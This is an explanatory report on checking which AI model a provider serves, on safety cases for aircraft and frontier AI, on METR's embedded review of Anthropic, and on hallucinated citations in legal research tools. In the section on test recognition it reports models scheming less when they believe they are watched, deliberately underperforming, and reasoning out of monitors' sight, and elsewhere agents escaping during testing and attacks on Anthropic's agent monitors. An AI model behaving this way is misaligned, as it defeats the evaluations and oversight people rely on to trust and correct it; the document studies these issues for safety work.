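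*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial substitution, in which a host secretly uses a different model for some requests. Honest hosts also change a model's output through hidden instructions or undocumented settings, but these changes tend to shift all the answers together. Partial substitution produces individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, and the test looks for those. It reportedly detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

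Nobody outside the company has reference weights for a closed model, but a reseller's customer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for unofficial resellers, which are popular where the official services are expensive or unavailable. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check for text patterns characteristic of the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. The text patterns are only statistical evidence of which model a reseller is running, but a drop of about 47 points matters to the buyer whatever the cause. A customer who buys directly from the developer can only compare today's answers with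 earlier ones.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Comparing answers word for word would be simpler than using statistics, but the same weights and prompt often give different text, even at the setting meant to remove chance. Language models normally choose each token at random from the more probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the text should be the same every time. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts at temperature zero, using two open models, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

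The main reason is rounding, which, as with the aircraft networks, makes the last digits of a sum depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the software may add in a different order when the batch size changes. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digits can switch which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The same prompt can get a different answer the second time because more people are using the service.

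In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published a way to prevent this. They rewrote the key calculations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the size of the batch. When they asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero, the ordinary software gave 80 different answers, while the new version gave the same answer every time. The new version took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

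An auditor who has the weights and the same set-up can now replay a request and treat any difference in the output as a sign that something has changed. Previously, a difference could have been noise. The set-up has to match closely because different chips may still round numbers differently. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, so a replay on one might not reproduce an answer from another.

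Replay can also work at higher temperatures, because a number called a seed determines the random choices. If the host and the auditor use the same seed, they should make nearly the same choices. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to check a host's output despite small rounding differences. Cheating is much harder than under a two-sample test, because the output has to match a nearly fixed sequence of tokens rather than just resemble the model's usual style.

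### What a provider can prove

To earn customers' trust, a provider can start by publishing a hash of its model's weights, which is a short string of characters computed from the weights file. Changing a single digit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. Computing it takes minutes at most, even for a large model. If an evaluator records the hash of the weights it tested, anyone who has the provider's file can later check whether it contains those weights.

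A customer who receives only text doesn't have the weights file and can't tell whether the server is using it. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the software around them. The engineer who got 218 valid calls from Kimi K2 had the right weights, so checking the hash would not have revealed the problem.

Hardware attestation can give customers some evidence that the model being served is the one that was tested. Some recent processors can run a program in a sealed area that the server's owner cannot read or alter. At start-up, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the tested system. If the software also checks the hash of the weights before loading them, the customer has evidence that both the software and the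 weights match the tested system.

This protection slows the server only slightly if the provider configures it well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with the protection on and off, on a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors. With it on and well configured, the server produced 1% to 3% less text in the same time. With standard software the loss could reach 30% to 40%, and the study did not measure the overhead of start-up or attestation. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that may benefit from a low figure, but Cai and colleagues at Berkeley also measured a loss of under 3% on an older Nvidia chip handling 64 requests at once.

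Customers then have to trust the chipmakers and trust that the seal holds against a server owner with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation. Attestation also does not show whether the software works. A sealed server with Anthropic's compiler bug would have correctly attested that it was running the faulty code.

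Evaluators have begun to use such hardware. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini. The hardware hid the test prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI, but the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without trusting whoever produced it, as with proof checkers in mathematics. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer also learns nothing about the weights.

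Producing the proofs used to be too slow to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion parameters (individual weights). A proof took 388 seconds to produce and about 2.4 seconds to check. *Sable* (November 2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens of text, that is 15 to 24 seconds instead of 16 minutes, though part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor.

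Speed still depends heavily on the equipment. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took about 104 seconds on ordinary processors to prove a run of the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, on only 16 tokens. *Sable* is not yet zero-knowledge, so it doesn't suit a company that must keep its weights secret. FlashProve, a rival system, is zero-knowledge and has a similar speed per parameter in use.

In tests, the lightweight scheme was much faster than zkLLM. The provider takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The customer checks them in about 12 milliseconds. This is closer to a spot check than a proof of the whole calculation, so it must rely on the risk of being caught to deter cheating.

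Even a complete proof covers only the calculation. It doesn't show that the committed weights are the ones tested for the system card, unless the testers recorded the same commitment. It also doesn't cover any filters or hidden instructions that the provider adds outside the proved calculation, or show that the answer is true.

### Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang's *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) combines several of these methods. Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wrote the essay in August after SpaceXAI asked for help publishing the recommendation engine behind its "For You" feed. Publishing the weights could have helped fraudsters and would not have shown which system the company was running.

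Tang argues that the same gap undermines the tests that AI companies publish with new models. The inspectors' tools may be open to everyone, but outsiders cannot confirm that the inspected system is the one they are using, or that the published transcripts are complete. A name like "Model 4.5" may refer to one model today and a different one tomorrow. Tang proposes three steps:

- The company puts a hash in the name of each released version, and runs the model with deterministic software so that others can replay its answers.
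- It runs the tests for the system card inside attested hardware, which keeps a permanent record of the inputs and the complete transcripts.
- It deposits an identical copy of the system in escrow and commits in advance to a time for releasing it, for instance once public models have overtaken it on every risk the company tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and rerun the tests.

Until the release, cryptographic proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular answers.

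Tang draws a comparison with reproducible builds in ordinary software. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the program that people install. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so users can detect whether somebody altered the program before it reached them. Tang describes this as the norm for proprietary operating systems, which seems too generous. The practice is best established in open-source projects such as Debian, and outsiders can't rebuild Windows because they don't have its source code. Buyers of closed software can still compare hashes to confirm that they all received the same file, but users of a closed AI model can't.

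Outsiders also couldn't rebuild most AI models from their source. Hatta (2026) points out that the result depends on the code, the training data, the random seeds, the chips' low-level software and how the company divided the work between machines. Tang's plan avoids this difficulty because it requires people to reproduce a finished model's answers, not its training.

For closed models, the escrow is the most important of the three steps, because a hash is of little use to customers who will never see the file, but it is also the slowest. A company that served a cheaper model under the old hash might not be exposed for years, and then only if someone had kept the answers needed to prove it. Attestation for everyday requests, as well as for the system card tests, would let customers check immediately whether they were getting the tested model. The overhead would be a few percent, which a large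 provider could probably accept.

Either check could catch faults like Anthropic's only if the hash covered the serving software and its settings as well as the weights. Such a hash would have changed in late August 2025, when Anthropic deployed the code that set off the compiler bug. Customers would have known they were no longer using exactly the system the company had tested, though not that anything was wrong with it. But companies update this software often, and customers who saw a new hash every few days might soon stop checking.

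## Safety cases: from aircraft to frontier AI models

A customer who has confirmed that a company is serving the model it tested still needs to know whether the test results justify relying on it. An assurance case explains why the tests and their results show that the system is good enough for a particular use. It is called a safety case if the claim is about safety. AI companies are starting to write safety cases for their most powerful models, as Waymo has done for its cars.

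### An assurance case for a simulated airspace

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) presents part of an assurance case for a digital twin, a simulation that copies a real system using data from it. This twin copies airspace managed from London and uses records of more than 20 million flights. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, are developing it to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. If the simulated aircraft descended unrealistically, an agent could learn to keep them apart in the simulator and then fail with real ones.

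The parts of the case fit together like this:

| Part | Purpose | Example from the airspace case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | What the whole case has to establish | The twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
| Context | The meaning and limits of that claim | Civil aircraft between 19,500 and 66,000 feet |
| Strategy | A way to divide the claim into parts | Separate arguments about the data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the AI agents |
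| Property claim | A narrower claim that evidence can support | The predictor captures how Boeing 737-800s descend |
| Evidence | Test results, records or reviews | A comparison of simulated and real airspeeds |
| Assumption | Something the authors take for granted | Airspeed is a relevant quantity to compare |
| Justification | The reason for a choice or an assumption | The model learns airspeed directly, and airspeed indicates how far an aircraft travels |

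The context sets the operating domain, which excludes military aircraft. The twin has only a simplified version of the lower airspace where aircraft climb from and descend to London's airports, so even a complete safety case would not justify using it to prepare an agent for traffic approaching Heathrow.

The four strategies depend on one another. For example, the records sometimes list the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now". If the researchers didn't correct this, simulated aircraft would descend too early even with a perfect predictor.

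The evidence about the Boeing 737-800 shows how much a reader can check. Controllers don't know an aircraft's weight or how fast its pilot will respond, so the predictor generates a range of possible descents. The researchers compared these with real flights kept out of the training data. In the upper part of the descent, the largest gap between the simulated and real airspeed distributions was 0.159, which means the shares of simulated and real aircraft flying below any given airspeed differed by at most about 16 percentage points. On a second measure, the simulated airspeeds would have to change by an average of 2.7 knots to match the real distribution.

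Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these figures. The standard industry model predicts only one path for each descent, so they can't use it as a benchmark for a range of paths. For now they check whether the distributions look similar and whether the predictor improves on their own earlier versions. They are stricter about the traffic scenarios that GPT-5 writes for the simulator, which must score 100% on a set of basic checks. GPT-5 reaches that score after it receives the software's error reports.

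The case lists the missing pass mark as an assumption, so a reader can find it quickly. The researchers don't yet claim to have assured the twin, but describe the case as a map of the evidence they still need. They also leave open whether anyone can assure the twin separately from the agents, since the two may behave unexpectedly together.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded near Kandahar a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had escaped and ignited on a very hot air pipe.

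BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The engineers had listed a fire in the relevant compartment as a hazard but underrated it. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", yet gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed that work without reading BAE's reports.

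Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork instead of using it to test whether the aircraft was safe. The long record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers had added mid-air refuelling only in 1982, for the Falklands War, so earlier flights could not have revealed any danger it introduced.

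### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper that the method encourages this kind of failure. An engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that supports this conclusion and explain away evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show how a system could cause harm, and then design the system to prevent it.

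In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson praised SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding. It relies on fixed requirements, documentary proof and frequent audits. The navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and it has not lost one certified under SUBSAFE. But SUBSAFE deals with one well-understood danger, and nobody could yet write an equivalent list of requirements for a frontier AI model.

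Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team did the job badly, and that teams can search for counter-arguments as part of writing a safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard notation for these counter-arguments, which engineers call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For the Nimrod, maintenance records of fuel leaks could have rebutted a claim that leaks were unlikely. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the late addition of mid-air refuelling. The team writing the safety case then has to answer each defeater or change the claim.

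This is a good reply if the person looking for defeaters wants to find them. But an author can instead fill a case with weak objections that are easy to answer. Outside review should prevent this, but Yu and colleagues explain why it often doesn't. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, and may check the presentation more than the argument.

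Yu and colleagues gave the task to four language models. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. Newer models may do better.

The evidence does not settle the dispute over whether safety cases are effective. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners mostly believe they are, but that few studies have measured this. Accidents are rare in the industries that use safety cases, so a fair comparison would take many years.

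### Arguments for releasing a powerful model

Aircraft designers specify what each part should do and then check that it does, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list further difficulties. A model's behaviour changes with the prompt and the tools around it, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. There is also often no agreed right answer to test against, so a developer may argue only that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. That argument depends on a sound comparison, and the old system may never have been tested either.

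In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an advanced AI system into four types:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the safeguards around the system would prevent a catastrophe.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

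Developers have relied mainly on inability, because tests can address it most directly. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument. Its top claim is that releasing a model to anyone with a free account poses no unacceptable risk, which they define as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They don't present the sketch as sufficient for a real model, but it can be followed down to a test result, here with an invented example:

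1. The developer lists the ways in which a model could contribute to such an event. One of them is an attack on a power grid's computers.
2. For each, experts set a red line, an ability that the model would need. Here it is breaking into a well-defended network without human help.
3. The developer claims that the model is below this red line. It also claims that the model will stay there for a year, even if users write better prompts, give it better tools or train it somewhat further.
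4. As evidence, it reports that the model failed all 60 tasks in a test of this ability.

With no successes in 60 independent attempts, the model's true success rate on such tasks is very probably below 5%, by the same rule that limited Waymo's rate of serious crashes. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million attempts without a success. The remaining assurance has to come from the argument, and a critic can challenge every step of it. The experts may have set the red line too high, since a weaker model might still help a skilled attacker. The list of dangers may be incomplete. The testers may also have given the model poor tools, which can cut its score sharply, as a poor scaffold did for GPT-4 on SWE-bench.

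The argument from inability also fails once a model can do the dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) concludes that the Astra model has reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing it therefore has to rest on safeguards.

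An argument about safeguards is harder to test because the outcome depends on how people respond to them. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The developer therefore also has to argue that it would notice the failed attempts and close the account in time.

### What Feakins, Habli and Morgan would change

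In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. Buhl's and Clymer's teams both justify safety cases for AI by their use in industries such as nuclear power, but this is a good reason only if AI developers follow the same practices as those industries.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI developers for starting safety cases too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and they keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. Most proposed cases for AI models concern a finished model and rely on testers having found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests.

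They also find gaps in the arguments. One published template goes straight from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. They warn that such cases could become "paper safety", documents that only confirm a decision already made, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar criticism and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

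Feakins and colleagues propose instead that a developer list the hazards before training and log what it does about each one. The developer would remove a hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk. A named person would then accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. British regulators expect companies to reduce risks until any further step would cost grossly more than it was worth, and the proposal would apply the same principle to AI.

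One example is a model that might help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users. The safety case would cover development, release and the period after release.

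Feakins and colleagues also question which harms a safety case should cover. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a model that pursues the wrong goal can do harm well below that scale, and a hospital or law firm is much more likely to face these smaller harms.

The complaint about timing is convincing. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face escaped during testing, so a safety case written for release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, described such cases as an "aspirational north star". By that November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

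A record of careful decisions is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft wing. An engineer can calculate how a thicker wing will respond to a load, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in the training data will affect a model's behaviour. They will therefore still need to rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

### Ten claims at 95%

Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim and in the whole case. Suppose a case needs ten independent claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. The reviewer should then be about 60% confident (0.95 to the power of 10) that all ten are true. To be 95% confident in the whole case, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5% confident in each claim.

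Engineers object to this calculation for several reasons. One is that claims in a real case are seldom independent. If the same team ran all the tests with the same faulty equipment, all ten claims could be wrong together. Without assuming independence, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever wrong at the same time, to 95%, if they are always wrong together.

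A safety case may also hold even if some of its claims are false. If either of two safeguards is enough, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, assuming they fail independently. A 3% chance of a shared flaw that defeats both would lower the reviewer's confidence that at least one works from 99.75% to about 97%.

Confidence figures are often the weakest part of a safety case. Waymo's 95% intervals come from counting crashes, but a reviewer who is "95% confident" that a list of dangers is complete is expressing an opinion. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that each could give implausible results. In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found it difficult,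 though the attempt helped them improve the argument.

Having 60% confidence in the case does not mean there is a 40% chance of disaster. If one claim is false, the case no longer establishes that the system is safe, but the system may still be safe.

The calculation is still a useful warning that a long chain of plausible claims can be weak, and it can help reviewers decide which claim to examine first. It would not have saved the Nimrod, because the engineers would have entered their own low estimate of the danger.

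### When a model recognises the test

Almost every argument about an AI model uses evidence of how it behaved in tests. This evidence is much weaker if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote, while working on a coding benchmark, that hidden tests would check its answer. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people; guessing would score 0.5.

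Feakins and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reduced scheming by a model from over 10% of test cases to under 1%. But the researchers also found that models schemed less when they believed they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, which could greatly weaken a safety case that relies on these results.

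Evaluators can check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs that it recognised a test, but this check is becoming less dependable. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in its initial training. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. A transcript that does not mention a test is therefore weaker evidence that the model did not recognise one, but the institute said that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

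Tests can also miss problems for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that some of the company's staff used for long tasks. It failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, partly because a model that works for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. A safety case based only on those tests would have been wrong. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. This is the continuing work that Feakins and colleagues ask for.

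An inability argument is especially vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, because a model that does badly on a test on purpose looks the same as one that can't do the task. The developer also has to claim that the model was trying, and support that claim with separate evidence.

### METR's access inside Anthropic

A safety regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft if its safety case is poor. Laws in the United States require frontier AI developers to disclose some risks, but no regulator has to approve their safety arguments before they release a model. Some companies have invited outside reviewers instead. The best-documented example is the work at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

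METR began by reviewing documents. In one review, METR (2025) examined an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including passages withheld from the public, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) later judged redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and how much the missing material mattered. In May 2026, METR (2026) openly disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research.

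Reviewers who work inside a company can find things they could not learn from documents. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had widened this access and started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received workspace and company equipment. METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders with deep access can still read the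 evidence and publish their conclusions.

The first major results, published on November 5, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company from August 12, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

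Most readers can't check how METR reached this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The terms allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

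The access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, while in the private version its central estimate was just below twofold and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

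Critics had raised doubts before METR published any of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

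METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in both May and November, which partly answers the charge about independence. The charge about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor's powers come from the law, and a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR can publish its disagreement, with redactions, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

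## Legal research tools: answers with sources that lawyers can check

AI legal research tools link their answers to the court decisions and statutes they drew on, so a lawyer who doubts a sentence can open the source and read it. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic, by contrast, cannot see much of the evidence behind it.

AI legal research tools use a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives extracts to a language model, which writes an answer and cites the documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, liken this to an open-book exam. The tool can look up an obscure case instead of relying on the model's memory, which may produce a plausible but wrong year.

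These tools can find the wrong source or describe the right one incorrectly. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. In an answer about the virtual world Second Life, Westlaw's tool found the right decision but presented the defendant company's promise to its users as the court's ruling.

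### The Stanford test

Vendors told lawyers that retrieval had largely solved hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Two companies made such claims without having published clear evidence for them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

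Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them on March 22, 2024, before testing the products, so they could not select questions afterwards to make the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into each product and scored the answers by hand. Someone who had not seen the scores marked 48 of the answers again and agreed with the original scores for 85% of them.

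They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted it as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citations.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
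| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated on about 43% of the questions. Retrieval helped, but part of the improvement came from the legal tools answering less often. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

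LexisNexis's claim can be true in a narrow sense, because its links lead to real documents. As the researchers point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also meet that standard. The company later wrote that it had promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations.

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own articles about legal practice, and not its main research tool. But the company had refused the researchers access to the main tool three times. It gave them access after they published, and the main tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The company also said that it had measured an accuracy of about 90% in its own tests on the kinds of questions customers ask.

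That last objection is partly valid, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and do not present their figures as error rates for everyday use. Their results still refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations.

### Tests since 2024

The products have changed since the Stanford team tested them in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a benchmark report from October 2025, compares three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT against lawyers who worked without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers and the sources they expected. At least two lawyers or librarians marked each response without knowing where it came from.

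The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% on accuracy, but the legal tools scored 6 points higher on citing relevant and valid sources. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. These are average marks with partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained a hallucination. The lawyers also lost marks for short answers that left out parts of the model answer.

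Readers can learn little from these results about the two products that most American lawyers use. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders were missing from the study. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores probably make the industry look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

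Court decisions offer some evidence about the missing products. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which someone relied on material made up by an AI system. It lists three US decisions from April 28 and 29, 2026 that involved Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel or a LexisNexis tool. The filings cited 11 invented cases in total. The entries don't prove that these tools invented the cases, since a lawyer may have used several tools or misremembered which one produced the text.

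### Four ways a citation can fail

A citation can fail because the case does not exist, because it does not support the statement, or because a later court has overruled it. An answer can also cite only sound cases and leave out a more important one. Some of these failures take much longer to find than others.

One of Lexis+ AI's answers in the Stanford test shows the difference. It concerned a driver who cannot produce identification. The tool answered that police may make a limited search of the car for it, as a court had allowed in a case called *Arturo D.*, and it cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353. A lawyer could check this answer as follows (the times for the first three steps are rough estimates):

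1. Does the case exist? The lawyer types the citation into a database, and *Lopez* appears. This takes seconds.
2. Does it support the statement? The lawyer reads the relevant part of *Lopez* and learns that the court overruled *Arturo D.*, so the answer is wrong. This takes several minutes, or longer if the opinion is difficult.
3. Is the law still good? The lawyer looks up the cases in a citator, a service that lists later decisions and flags those that overruled a case. This takes a minute or two, but the lawyer has to look up *Arturo D.* as well as *Lopez*, because *Lopez* is the case that did the overruling.
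4. Is a better authority missing? There may be a newer decision, a statute or a case with closer facts that the tool did not find. Nothing in the answer points to it, so the lawyer has to search as if the tool had never been used. In the Vals AI test, lawyers took 25 minutes on average to research and answer a question, according to Mondaq.

The third check can mislead a hurried reader. When the Stanford researchers asked about the "undue burden" standard in abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited a case that was still valid, and the company's citator marked it with a positive symbol. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, possibly because its software withheld citations that had a warning flag. This left the reader without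 a link to check one of the statements most likely to be wrong.

### Can software do the checking?

Language models can help check whether a case supports an argument, but no program can settle this as conclusively as a proof checker settles whether a proof is valid. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent New York decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The best model was right 97% of the time, but it had helped to build the test, which may have favoured it. Overall, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address, some of which were true as general statements of law.

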